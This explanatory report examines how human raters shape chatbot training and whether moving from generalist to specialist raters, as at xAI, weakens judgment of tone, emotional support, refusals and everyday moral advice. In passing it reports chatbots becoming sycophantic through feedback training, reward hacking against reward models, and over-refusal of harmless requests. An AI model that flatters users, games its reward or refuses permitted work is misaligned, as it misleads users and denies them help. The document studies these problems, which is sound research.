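# Who judges ordinary conversation when AI companies hire experts to rate chatbots

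## How people's ratings train a chatbot, and what counts as ordinary conversation

Companies that build chatbots train them partly on human judgment. They show people two or more answers to the same message, ask which is better, and adjust the model to produce more answers like the preferred ones. Much of this work used to go to generalist raters, who judge answers on many subjects and are hired without a credential in any of them. AI companies have been moving it to specialist raters, such as chemists, accountants and doctors, who are hired for a degree, a licence or experience in a field. Medical training clearly helps a rater judge an answer about drug interactions, but a lot of what people type into a chatbot is very different from that kind of question.

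Suppose a user writes that a friend has cancelled dinner an hour beforehand, for the third time running, and adds, "I'm done with her." The assistant could agree that the friend is selfish, sympathise and ask whether the friend has said what is going on, draft a text message, or offer five tips on setting boundaries. Training made one of these replies far more likely than the rest, though nobody at the company wrote it in advance. Several groups of people, along with some software, taught the assistant to answer that way at different stages of training.

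### From example answers to a trained model

The process starts with a model that can only continue text. In an example from Lambert's (2025) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, such a model completed a sentence about who was US president in 2006 with the right name, then added scraps of unrelated web text. Engineers first train the model to imitate example answers written by people or existing models. This step, called supervised fine-tuning, teaches the model the form of a reply and an approximate style.

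Training by imitation needs an ideal answer to copy, but Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, point out that tone, politeness and safety are hard to pin down in a single "correct" response. People find it much easier to choose between two replies, so in the next step raters compare them. Some early projects gave raters an eight-point scale running from a strong preference for one reply to a strong preference for the other, though the engineers reduced these ratings to a plain win or loss before training. The resulting records are called preference data. Lambert stresses that the winning reply need not be correct in any absolute sense. Raters only have to prefer it to the other reply, and both may be poor.

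From the preference data engineers fit a reward model, usually a language model altered so that it outputs a single number, a score, for any reply to any message. The standard link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the two scores and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If the reply that sympathises and asks a question about the friend scores 1.5, and the reply that calls the friend selfish scores 0.5, the difference is 1. Since $\sigma(1)$ is about 0.73, the formula gives about a 73% chance that a rater will choose the sympathetic reply. A difference of 3 would raise that to about 95%, and equal scores would make it 50%. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

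Only the difference between the two scores matters, so scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would give the same 73%, and a high score does not by itself mean a good reply. The formula also has no term for who compared the replies. If most of the raters like hearing that the friend is selfish, that reply gets the higher score, and raters with other tastes would have produced different scores from the same pair.

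The last stage is reinforcement learning. The chatbot writes replies to a large set of messages, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the chatbot's parameters to make high-scoring replies more likely. A judgment that a rater made in a few seconds can therefore affect replies to messages that no rater saw. The reward model only approximates human judgment, so a chatbot trained against it for long enough can drift into replies that score well but aren't good. To limit this, engineers subtract from the score a penalty that grows as the chatbot moves away from its fine-tuned version. Some developers skip the reward model and train the chatbot directly on raters' comparisons, a method called direct preference optimisation.

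### Automatic checks and AI judges

Human comparisons are one of several signals used in training. OpenAI described its own mix in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which it published after withdrawing an update to its GPT-4o model. The company asks whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and in line with its Model Spec (a written statement of how the model should act), and whether users like them. How it weights these signals against each other shapes the model's behaviour.

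Some training signals need no human opinion. A verifiable reward is a score given by an automatic check, such as whether the final answer to a maths problem matches the known solution or whether a piece of code passes its tests. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that work of this kind often centres on mathematics and coding, because a program can check whether those answers are right. Developers have put fast-growing amounts of computing power into training with verifiable rewards since late 2024. These rewards can also cover a few features of prose. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) describes code that checks length, required keywords, formatting, counts and simple structure. Such code could confirm that the reply about the cancelled dinner has fewer than 100 words and no bullet points, but it could not judge whether the reply is kind.

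Developers can use an AI judge for that, a language model that scores or compares answers in place of a person. Often the judge works from a rubric, a list of criteria such as "acknowledges the user's frustration" or "does not condemn the absent friend". It marks the reply on each criterion, and a program combines the marks into one score. The training is then only as good as the judge. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) describes a case very close to the dinner example. Anthropic wanted its model Claude to flatter people less when they asked about relationships. It built artificial relationship scenarios, had Claude write two responses to each, and had a separate copy of Claude grade how well the responses followed the company's constitution, its specification for Claude's behaviour. Software did the grading that a rater might once have done, and human judgment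 went into writing the constitution and deciding what the scenarios should look like.

Lambert writes that the exact balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown, so outsiders can't tell how much of a chatbot's manner comes from each. This makes arguments about raters harder to settle, because outsiders can see whom a company hires more easily than how it uses the raters' choices.

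### The four parts of ordinary conversation

In this report, ordinary conversation means tone, emotional support, decisions to refuse requests, and advice on everyday right and wrong. A degree in chemistry does not obviously help anyone judge these, and no program can grade them.

Lambert illustrates tone with two replies to someone panicking about a presentation the next day. One tells the user they'll be fine and should practise a few times, get some sleep and stop overthinking it. The other calls the stress a normal reaction and suggests doing one quick run-through, choosing one or two main points, and then resting. The advice is nearly the same, and both replies would pass a check on content, length or format. Most people would probably pick the warmer reply, but some would be glad of the brisk one, so the right tone depends on who is asking.

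Emotional support is harder still, because there may be no question to answer. Suppose a user writes that their father died in March and nobody at work knows. If a reply helps, the benefit comes after the chat, perhaps when the user sleeps or tells a colleague the following week, and the training process doesn't record it. The process can record a thumbs-up, which measures how the reply felt at the time, but OpenAI concedes that user feedback sometimes favours more agreeable responses. Training on that feedback is one way a chatbot can become sycophantic, meaning that it agrees with or flatters users at the expense of accuracy or the users' own interests.

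Refusals also require judgment. Suppose a parent asks how many paracetamol tablets would be dangerous for a three-year-old. Nearly everyone who sends that message has just found an open packet on the floor, though a very few may intend harm. Software can easily detect whether the assistant refused. Whether it should have refused depends on who is likely to be asking and how bad each kind of mistake would be, which a pharmacist can't determine just from knowing the dose. Declining a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one is called over-refusal. A developer could eliminate it by penalising every refusal, but the assistant would then also stop refusing requests that nearly everyone wants it to refuse.

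Advice on everyday right and wrong covers questions like whether to tell a friend that her partner is on a dating app. Thoughtful people disagree about such questions, so there is no answer key, and the assistant usually hears only one side. Anthropic found conversations in which Claude fully agreed that the other person was in the wrong, based only on the user's account. Companies sometimes settle these matters by policy. The Decoder reported that OpenAI had decided ChatGPT would stop directly answering prompts like "Should I break up?" and would instead ask follow-up questions to help users weigh their options. An automatic check could probably enforce that rule, but it could not establish whether the rule is a good one.

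Real messages mix these. The message about the cancelled dinner calls for the right tone and some support, and if the user asks whether to drop the friend, it also raises a question of right and wrong.

### How much chatbot use is personal

More than a billion people use ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026). Most of what individuals do with it is not work. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT*, a summary of a large OpenAI usage study from September 2025, puts messages outside work at over 70%, up from 53% a year before. That includes meal plans and homework, however, and the narrower figures are much smaller. Euronews (2025), reporting the same study, gives just under 2% of messages for companionship and social or emotional issues. (Two per cent of 2.5 billion is still 50 million messages a day.)

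Other counts are far higher, and much of the gap seems to come from definitions. OpenAI's *Signals individual data*, a page of regularly updated usage statistics, counts a message as "expressing" only if the user shares views or feelings and wants no information or action in return. "I'm done with her" would qualify, but adding "should I text her?" would make the message "asking". In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) suggest that the second form is typical. They collected 202,590 complete conversations from 1,252 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, and one of them read 100 expressive conversations from each country in full. Hardly any contained only feelings. People described a long-distance relationship and then asked whether the age gap was acceptable, or listed symptoms and asked what a new medicine did.

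Under their looser definition, which covers sharing emotions, statements or reflections, expressive conversations grew from a few per cent to roughly a fifth of the total in each country over three years. Individual users changed too, with the expressive share rising by an average of 13.7 percentage points between their first three active months and their last three. The participants were paid online micro-workers who volunteered their histories, and two thirds were men, so the percentages may not hold for other populations, though the upward trend probably does. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), another study of users' ChatGPT conversations, also found that companion-style use was less common than other kinds but gradually rising, and often about mental health.

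People ask chatbots for advice more often than for comfort. In a sample of a million Claude conversations from March and April 2026, Anthropic classed about 6% as requests for personal guidance, in which people asked what they should do. Health and wellness made up 27% of these, careers 26%, relationships 12% and personal finance 11%. A doctor or an accountant could judge some of these requests well, so not all of them count as ordinary conversation in the sense above.

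Surveys, which count people rather than messages, give higher figures. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) cites findings that 24% of US adults had used chatbots for mental health and 16% had used AI for social companionship, and that an estimated 8% of UK adults use AI for emotional purposes every week. In a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, 82% had used AI to look something up, 68% had asked it for advice and 33% had used it as a companion (Gault, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, 2026). Those who used AI as a friend were lonelier, though it is unclear from the survey whether the loneliness or the AI use came first.

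Openly emotional talk is a small share of chatbot traffic by the companies' own figures, but a large minority of people have turned to a chatbot for it at some point. Requests for advice are more common than emotional talk. Every reply has a tone, though, even one about a spreadsheet. OpenAI admitted in 2025 that "deeply personal advice" had not been a primary focus and that it had seen much less of this use a year earlier.

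### Three claims inside one worry

People who worry about the move to specialist raters may be making any of three claims, each of which can be true without the others.

One claim is that companies now collect fewer human judgments of ordinary conversation. Events such as xAI's 2025 decision to lay off generalist raters while recruiting specialists prompt this claim, which can be tested against hiring records and published datasets. Fewer judgments need not mean worse replies, because a company can reuse old comparisons or have AI judges do the work. But Lambert explains that preference data works best when raters compare replies from the model in training or a close relative, so judgments of replies from 2023 become less useful for training newer models.

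Another claim is that the people who now do the judging are worse at it. Coyne (2026) argues in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that a rater sometimes serves as a source of evidence, and that a company should then choose raters for what they are in a position to know, as an oncologist is with chemotherapy. When the question is whether a reply is offensive or cold, the relevant fact may be what most people would feel. Coyne sees two sorts of rater as qualified to judge that: someone with a good sense of the community's views, or an ordinary member of a representative pool. A medical degree doesn't make someone either sort of rater, but it doesn't disqualify them, so testing the claim requires experiments in which experts and lay raters (people with no professional training in the quality at issue) judge the same replies.

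The last claim is about whether raters have the right to decide. Perhaps no fact settles whether to tell the friend about the dating app, and somebody simply has to decide how the assistant will answer the millions of people who ask. Coyne calls this the authority model of rating. He suggests that raters can have this authority if they are a random or representative selection of the population and the company agrees to be bound by their choices. A panel of specialists fails that test, but so did the generalist raters before them, whom companies hired rather than chose at random, so replacing them with specialists cannot have removed any legitimacy. The change could still widen the gap between the raters' judgments and the public's, which surveys can measure by comparing how different groups judge the same material.

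Coyne also describes an arrangement in which raters have no independent say. They extend the company's views to cases its staff have no time to consider, and the company may overrule them at any time. If raters work this way, their backgrounds matter mainly for how faithfully they follow instructions, and an objection to how ChatGPT handles "Should I break up?" is an objection to OpenAI's policy.

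## Theory: when a change of raters weakens supervision

A company that hires chemists to compare answers about chemistry keeps the comparisons it already has about personal matters such as grief and cancelled dinners. So it isn't obvious why hiring them would make its chatbot worse at personal conversation. The simplest argument that it would is statistical, and it is easiest to follow with an invented example.

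### One style preference for every prompt

Suppose raters compare pairs of replies in which one is blunt and the other gentle. Specialist raters handle the technical prompts and pick the blunt reply 80% of the time. Other raters handle the personal prompts and pick it 30% of the time. Suppose also that the reward model learns one preference about style and applies it to every prompt. If $s$ is the technical share of the data, that preference is

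$$P(\text{blunt}) = 0.8s + 0.3(1-s) = 0.3 + 0.5s$$

At $s = 0.2$ this comes to 40%, so the gentle reply scores higher everywhere. At $s = 0.8$ it comes to 70%, so the blunt reply scores higher everywhere, even in answer to someone whose father has just died. The switch happens at $s = 0.4$, where it is exactly 50%. No rater has changed their mind, and the people who judge personal prompts still favour the gentle reply by 70 to 30.

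One might expect a 70% preference to produce a chatbot that is blunt 70% of the time. In fact training exaggerates majorities, as Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) show in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*. The cause is the penalty for drifting away from the starting version. If $\beta$ is the strength of that penalty and there are two possible replies, the ideal end point of training gives each reply $y$ a probability proportional to

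$$\pi_{\text{start}}(y)\; p^{1/\beta}$$

where $\pi_{\text{start}}(y)$ is the starting model's probability of writing that reply and $p$ is the share of raters who prefer it. Developers typically set $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises the raters' shares to the 10th power or higher. At $\beta = 0.1$, an 80% majority becomes 99.9999% of the output. In the invented example, if the starting model is equally likely to write either reply, the chatbot ends up blunt about 1.7% of the time at $s = 0.2$ and 99.98% of the time at $s = 0.8$. A real training run may stop well short of that end point, but it moves in the same direction. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* derives a more general version: the 2026 paper shows that if an unwanted trait is over-represented among high-scoring replies, stronger optimisation makes it more common.

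Raters disagreed 37% of the time in one Anthropic dataset that Slocum and colleagues used. If much of that disagreement was carelessness, exaggerating the majority's preference can be useful because it corrects for those errors. But it does harm when the minority's choices reflect real preferences.

### What the reward model cannot see

The example's weak point is its assumption that the reward model learns only one preference. The model's input includes the prompt, so it could learn to score bluntness high after "my code won't compile" and low after "my father died". The technical share would then no longer affect the result.

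Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that standard training averages over "hidden context", meaning anything that influenced the rater but is missing from the reward model's input. The resulting scores rank replies by Borda count, a voting rule that orders options by how often each beats the others on average. With only two replies, the Borda count is the percentage of pooled ratings that favor each reply. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) derives the same rule for raters who disagree about the same prompt.

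Their example is a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The reward model has no information about which customers are poor, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less. This is slightly better for most customers but much worse for the students who needed to know about the grant.

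A prompt usually shows what kind of request it is, but not who rated the replies. Suppose the company also gives personal prompts to specialists, who prefer blunt replies there too. The formula then applies again, with $s$ now standing for the specialists' share of the personal comparisons, and better reading of the prompt can't help. The pooling argument is therefore fairly weak if a company adds chemists to rate chemistry, and much stronger if it has chemists rate everything.

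Whether specialists carry their tastes over to ordinary conversation has to be tested. Groups of raters seem to differ, at least modestly, in the tone they prefer. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) compares three collections of human choices and finds that raters favoured politer replies in two of them, while votes from a general chatbot "arena", where users compare models, showed almost no such preference. The prompts also differed, so the raters may not account for the whole gap.

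### A smaller share and a smaller number

If a reward model does keep the two kinds of prompt apart, a company that collects fewer personal comparisons loses only precision. Say 70% of the relevant people prefer the gentle reply. An estimate based on $n$ comparisons has a standard error (its typical distance from the truth) of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{n}}$$

The standard error is about 4.6 percentage points with 100 comparisons and 0.7 with 4,000. Even with 100, 50% is more than four standard errors away, so the company would almost never be wrong about which reply most people prefer.

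A fall in the share of personal comparisons is therefore a different problem from a fall in their number, though the same news about hiring could reflect either. In the table, which continues the invented example, a company starts with 5,000 comparisons and then either adds technical ones or cuts personal ones.

| Comparisons | Technical share | Preference for bluntness, if the reward model pools all prompts | Preference for bluntness on personal prompts, if it separates them |
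|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 technical, 4,000 personal | 20% | 40% | 30%, give or take 0.7 points |
| 16,000 technical, 4,000 personal | 80% | 70% | 30%, give or take 0.7 points |
| 1,000 technical, 250 personal | 80% | 70% | 30%, give or take 2.9 points |

Noise can still do harm, however. The calculation assumes that every personal comparison bears on one question with a clear answer, but real conversations include bereavement, panic and quarrels between flatmates. If 4,000 comparisons are spread evenly over 40 kinds of situation, each kind gets only 100. Where the true majority is only 55%, a sample of 100 will have the wrong majority about 15% of the time, and training will then exaggerate it.

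### How well reward models tell prompts apart

Companies keep their reward models private, but tests of published ones put them between the two extremes. Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, had language models write four replies in different styles to each of about 1,100 requests, then reword each request so that only one of the replies suited it. For a question about armed robbery, one wording asked for a precise legal definition and another for an explanation to give teenagers at a safety workshop. A reward model that always favoured the same style would do no better than chance on this test, because every reply is the right one for some wording. Among the 24 reward models and scoring set-ups tested, the best score was 70% for choosing the fitting reply from a pair, against 50% for guessing, and 49% for choosing it from all four, against 25%. So these models do use the prompt, but not reliably.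 They may also do worse with people in distress, who seldom say what tone they would like, because the test's requests were written to signal the style wanted.

Reward models tend to rely on general patterns when they judge unfamiliar pairs of replies. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) trained the same small reward model 25 times on different subsets of two datasets in which users had chosen between chatbot replies, and compared how well it predicted each choice when that choice was in the training data and when it was not. On unseen pairs, the models favoured longer replies and replies that did what the user asked. They had to memorise the cases in which a rater preferred a refusal. Because these exceptions have to be in the data, having fewer comparisons should hurt the learning of refusals more than most things. In one dataset the models were also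 much worse at predicting unseen choices by people with no more than secondary education, but nearly all of those people came from a separate round of recruitment, so schooling may not be the reason. These findings are correlations, though a larger model showed the same pattern.

*Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) reports that deleting the question changed reward scores less than deleting parts of the answer. That experiment used reasoning problems, so it is only weak evidence about chat.

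A more direct test is to train a reward model on one specialist field and check its scores in other fields. Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, started with a reward model that preferred sound advice to harmful advice in all 799 test pairs. They trained it further on 1,000 pairs from a single field, with the labels reversed to mark the harmful advice as better. The model then preferred the harmful reply in 55% of the tests about relationships when the training field was medicine, and in 90% when it was finance. Its overall score on a standard benchmark fell by only about five points.

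The control condition is closer to real practice, since no company would reverse its labels on purpose. Puri and Prakash trained another copy of the reward model on 1,000 medical pairs in which both replies were sound and the politer one was labelled as better. That copy still scored sound relationship advice above harmful advice 98% of the time, but the average gap between the two scores shrank from 43.6 to 4.3. Both experiments used training data from only one field, so the effect would presumably be smaller if a company also included comparisons of replies about personal matters. The researchers also did not train a chatbot on the altered scores.

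A subject's share of the data doesn't reliably predict a model's performance on that subject. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open model, describes trials in which adding coding prompts to the preference data lowered the model's scores on coding tests. What a model learns from a comparison depends on how the two replies differ as well as on the topic of the prompt. The $s$ in the invented example doesn't account for how the replies differ.

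### Three reasons to ask a rater

All of this assumes that the raters' preferences should be preserved. In Coyne's three accounts of the role, a rater extends the designers' judgment, provides evidence, or exercises authority on behalf of the public. Whether a company should preserve the raters' preferences depends on which account applies, and each implies a different way to run the work.

| | Extension | Evidence about facts | Evidence about community views | Authority |
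|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selecting raters | People who judge as the designers would | People with relevant knowledge | A representative pool, or people who know the community well | A random, representative group |
| Instructing them | "Which reply best fits company policy?" | "Given what you know, is this harmful?" | "Would most people find this offensive?" | "Should the system be able to say this?" |
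| Checking them | Against the designers' own answers, or each other | Against each other | Disagreement is expected, so neither check fits | Neither check fits |
| Combining answers | A majority verdict will do | A majority verdict will usually do | Keep the percentages | Depends on what is fair; majority rule is the usual starting point |

Coyne reads OpenAI's 2022 work on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, as extension, because the researchers screened raters partly for agreement with them and wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. Anthropic's work that year fits the evidence account better, because its researchers let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit and dismissed very few of them.

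A company runs into trouble when it mixes conflicting accounts. If it wants to learn what the community finds cold but drops every rater who disagrees with its staff, it will mostly learn what its staff find cold. If it tells raters only to make replies "helpful, truthful, and harmless", some will guess at company policy while others follow their consciences, and the data will mix the two. Coyne also warns that a company can advertise its raters' independence while quietly keeping control, so that the raters seem to share the blame for a bad reply.

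Standard training is poorly suited to any account that depends on what percentage of raters hold each view. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that reward models scored two replies as far apart when raters disagreed about which was better as when they agreed, even after training on every rater's individual label. Training the chatbot then widens the gap further. Slocum and colleagues propose splitting the training penalty into two parts with separate strengths. This can in principle make a chatbot's answers match the spread of opinion, although a setting short of full proportionality worked best in their experiments.

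For tone, matching the spread of opinion would be an odd goal anyway. Suppose 30% of upset people want bluntness and the rest want gentleness. A chatbot that is blunt to a random 30% of them and gentle to the rest gives 58% the tone they like, while one that is gentle to everybody gives 70% the tone they like. To do better than 70%, a chatbot needs some idea of who is asking.

### Tone, support and refusals

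Coyne would leave style mainly to the designers, political controversy to representative authority, and factual accuracy to people with expertise. He would judge offensiveness by evidence about community standards. He bases his argument about style on something like property rights. A chatbot's manner is part of a company's product and reputation, and perhaps of its speech, so outsiders have no standing to insist on an excited or neutral tone.

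That seems right for a chatbot's everyday voice. It is less convincing when the user is panicking or grieving. The company may choose the chatbot's tone, but whether a brisk reply calms a frightened person is a fact about that person, and the company can be wrong about it. Coyne allows for this in his paper. He lists whether a tone is culturally appropriate among the questions that community standards settle, and he accepts that raters may know customers' preferences better than designers do.

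Coyne has another, stronger argument for company control. When the designers' judgment governs, they are clearly responsible for any harm, whereas a company that defers to a panel can blame the panel. But a company can keep the responsibility and still consult people who know more than it does. Coyne allows for this too, saying that designers who want the chatbot to meet an outside standard should choose raters who understand that standard. The company could choose the chatbot's usual voice, then use evidence about what helps distressed users to decide when the chatbot should depart from it.

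Judging emotional support then depends largely on evidence, which more than one kind of person may have. Clinicians may know which replies lead people to seek help. Someone who has lost a parent may notice that a consoling phrase hurts when nobody else does. A physics degree gives a rater no particular advantage in either respect. Coyne draws on standpoint epistemology, the view that people's social position affects what they can know, and concludes that a company looking for harms needs a varied pool of raters more than a proportional one.

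No single account covers refusals. Even if a pharmacist supplies the paracetamol dose and records show who tends to ask about it, somebody still has to decide how much risk to accept. Coyne's nearest example is whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 US presidential election or decline to answer. He assigns that choice to representative authority, even though who won is a plain fact, because a refusal to answer raises questions of democratic legitimacy. Historians hired to rate the refusal could give excellent evidence about who won, but that wouldn't settle whether the chatbot should answer. Most refusals are far less political, and the company has a fair claim to decide those because it is responsible for the consequences.

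### Whether anyone is an expert in everyday ethics

Advice on right and wrong is the hardest case, because applying Coyne's method requires knowing whether moral questions have correct answers, and philosophers haven't settled that. If there is a correct answer to whether to tell the friend about the dating app, the company should look for raters who are good at finding it. If there isn't, ratings can't be evidence of one, and the company or the public's representatives have to make the choice.

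Lohmar (2021), in *Future Selves and Present Moral Philosophers*, argues that some people are better than others at answering moral questions. He begins with someone who is unsure whether to become vegetarian. This person gathers facts, looks for bias in their own thinking, and talks to people they respect. They expect to judge better afterwards, since otherwise the effort would be pointless. So a person's later self can be more reliable than their earlier self on a moral question.

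Moral philosophers reflect on moral questions for a living. Lohmar adds other advantages that the philosopher Peter Singer had listed, such as skill with arguments, a clearer grasp of moral concepts and knowledge of moral theories. Lohmar finds it highly plausible that an average person given all of these, along with the relevant literature and colleagues who raise objections, would become more reliable. He grants that philosophers probably have biases, but thinks those biases would have to be both peculiar to philosophers and very strong to cancel out the extra reflection. He does not claim that philosophers are as reliable as doctors or engineers are in their own fields.

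Archard (2011), in *Why moral philosophers are not and should not be moral experts*, doubts philosophers' moral expertise because even a developed moral theory, he argues, rests in the end on common-sense morality, the basic precepts that ordinary people already know and live by. He rejects two other reasons that sceptics give: that moral philosophers disagree sharply with one another, and that nobody has a clear way to identify the good ones. A company can't test a moral philosopher against known results as it can a chemist. Archard adds that even if philosophers have some limited expertise, the values of autonomy and democracy give them reason not to want others to defer to it. Lohmar notes that another philosopher, Gordon, has rejected Archard's sceptical argument.

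Philosophers disagree about how good they are at judging moral problems, the skill that matters most for rating. *An Empirical Perspective on Moral Expertise*, a global survey in which philosophers assessed their own profession, found wide agreement that they are better at analysing moral problems and less agreement that they are better at judging them, though most respondents believed both. Readers' preferences can't settle who judges better either. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Dillion and colleagues that people may see language models' moral advice as equal to or better than that of professional ethicists, but those readers had no correct answers to check the advice against.

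For *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026), three raters judged each moral scenario and recorded their reasons. The researchers used the majority answer only as a practical point of comparison, not as moral truth. The reasons are useful because two people can choose the same answer for reasons that would lead them to disagree in the next case.

A degree in chemistry or accounting doesn't bring any of the advantages Lohmar describes, so even his optimistic view gives a company no reason to prefer either these specialists or the generalist raters they replaced for moral questions. His point about later selves may be more useful. Someone who picks between two replies in a few seconds is like the earlier self, who hasn't yet thought the question through. If Lohmar is right, paying raters to spend an hour on the dating-app question might improve the data more than replacing them would.

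### Separate pipelines and how to weigh them

Because different accounts suit different qualities, Coyne recommends that companies stop relying on one overall preference. They would collect separate judgments of qualities such as accuracy, tone and offensiveness, each with its own raters, instructions, checks and way of combining answers. This would cost more, and he accepts that at some point another pipeline isn't worth adding. He also cites research in which separate ratings of each aspect worked better than overall ones.

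With separate pipelines, a chemist's rating of the chemistry would no longer also count as a rating of tone. That would not be enough to fix the pooling in the invented example, because a reward model for tone alone could still learn one preference from technical and personal prompts together. The company would also have to separate the kinds of prompt. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) offers some support for separating them. Criteria that an AI judge had learned on one kind of task sometimes helped on another, but poorly matched criteria could make the judge much less accurate than it was with no learned criteria.

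The company must then combine the scores. Suppose a blunt reply scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.3 for kindness, and a warmer one scores 0.7 and 0.8. If accuracy has a weight of $w$ and kindness has a weight of $1-w$, the blunt reply gets the higher total only when $w$ is above about 0.71. Neither an expert on accuracy nor an expert on kindness can say whether that weight is too high.

Coyne leaves this problem open. He suggests that designers could decide whether to settle the weights, like everything else, by extension, evidence or authority, but somebody would still have to choose among the three. He also observes that a single overall score already contains a weighting, so companies that keep one pipeline still face the problem. In the pooled example, the technical share of the data determined the weighting. Gentle replies lost once that share passed 40%, and the person who set the share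 may only have been setting a recruitment budget.

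## Hiring records and published datasets: who rates what

Few companies announce a change of raters, but xAI, the Elon Musk company that makes the Grok chatbot, did. It employed them directly, so it had to lay people off when it decided it wanted a different kind of rater.

### The change at xAI

In early September 2025 xAI's data annotation team was the largest at the company, with about 1,500 members, about 700 of them added since February. On Thursday 11 September xAI asked them to take tests that would sort them by strengths and interests. Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk’s Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees*, which relays reporting by Business Insider, lists coding, finance and medicine as subjects of the tests. More than 200 people completed the tests, which were due on Friday morning. That night xAI laid off at least 500 people, a third of the team, telling them by email that it no longer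 needed "most generalist AI tutor positions". It then announced on X that it would immediately make its specialist team ten times larger, hiring in science, finance, medicine, safety and other fields.

The generalists did varied work. Entrepreneur mentions annotating videos and writing assignments, and Deccan Chronicle's *Elon Musk's xAI Lays Off Hundreds of Data Annotators* describes the team as categorising raw data and putting it in context. The Washington Post's *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users* reports that xAI had also hired members of its human data team to help shape how Grok responds to users. But annotating videos doesn't teach Grok how to answer someone who is upset, so when xAI lost 500 generalists, it probably lost fewer than 500 people who judged conversation.

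According to Outlook Business' *Elon Musk’s xAI Lays Off at Least 500 Staff*, xAI's sorting tests also covered safety and Grok's personality and behaviour. The company seems to have treated personality as another speciality for which it could select talented people.

xAI's recruitment in 2026 fits that reading. In March it was advertising for bankers, portfolio managers, traders and credit analysts to teach Grok subjects such as distressed investing, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Hiring Credit Experts, Bankers to Teach Grok Finance* (2026). Since the start of the year it had also been recruiting accountants, scientists, and comedians to improve Grok's humour. Humour is part of tone, but skill at comedy may not help much with a message about a parent's death.

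Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Pauses Hiring for Specialists to Train Grok Chatbot* (2026) reported on 3 June, citing people with knowledge of the matter, that the company had stopped hiring these professionals. Within a week, xAI had put an engineer from Starlink, SpaceX's satellite-internet service, in charge of the human data team. According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Taps Starlink Staffer to Run Grok Training Team* (2026), the internal note about the appointment put the number of experts on the team in the hundreds. If the specialist team grew tenfold and then kept its size, it must have started with fewer than 100 people. The promised growth may also never have fully happened.

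xAI's hiring record shows a sharp cut in generalists, several months of hiring specialists (some of them for humour), and then a pause. This is good evidence that the company changed its mind about whom to employ, but much weaker evidence about how many judgments of ordinary conversation Grok's training lost.

### The market for expert raters

xAI's rivals typically rely on contractors from outside firms. An outside firm can end a project without any public announcement, so a similar change elsewhere could easily go unreported. Bloomberg Law's *The New White-Collar Gig Economy* (2025) names Mercor, Surge AI, Scale AI and Turing among the firms that supply this labour. They recruit bankers, lawyers, engineers and doctors, and pay some of them hundreds of dollars an hour. By October 2026 recruiters were offering attorneys up to $400 an hour, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an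 Hour to Train Models* (2026). xAI's own tutors had earned between $45 and $100 an hour in 2025.

Those top rates are a poor guide to typical earnings. *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), a New York Times article syndicated in The Star, reports that Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day. That averages about $133 each a day, which an attorney on $400 an hour would earn in 20 minutes. Professional credentials do not guarantee high pay either. *The AI Training Rate Card*, a count by the job board AITraining.jobs, found 3,988 open roles with a stated hourly rate on 4 December 2026. For US roles in law, medicine and finance, the median advertised rate ranged from $24 an hour at one firm to $300 at Surge AI.

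Josh Dzieza's *You Could Be Next* (2026), a feature for The Verge and New York Magazine based on interviews with more than 30 workers, explains why AI companies want these people. Chatbots trained on ratings had learned to sound clever but weren't reliable enough to be very useful, except in programming, where work can be checked automatically. Financial analyses and advertisements have no such check, so the companies tried to create one by paying professionals to write detailed criteria for good work in their fields. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, discusses the same demand in Conversations with Tyler's *Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work*, including why AI labs need rubrics more than raw text.

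Much of the new spending on specialists therefore pays for work that generalist raters never did, so these specialists aren't replacing the people who used to judge things like whether a reply was too cold. Dzieza describes people writing rubrics, grading other people's rubrics, writing ideal answers, explaining the reasoning behind those answers step by step, and inventing questions that current models get wrong. On some projects, a team of professionals acts out a business and produces a hundred or more files for it. One team played a mining firm deciding whether to move into data centres.

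The firms also use the idea of expertise loosely. Scale AI claims more than 700,000 workers with a college degree, a master's degree or a doctorate, and a college degree alone would qualify many ordinary people as experts. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a workforce that includes laid-off corporate professionals, underemployed writers, people with full-time jobs elsewhere and recent graduates with advanced degrees. A firm can describe all of them as highly educated even when it has them rate small talk.

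### People still paid to judge tone

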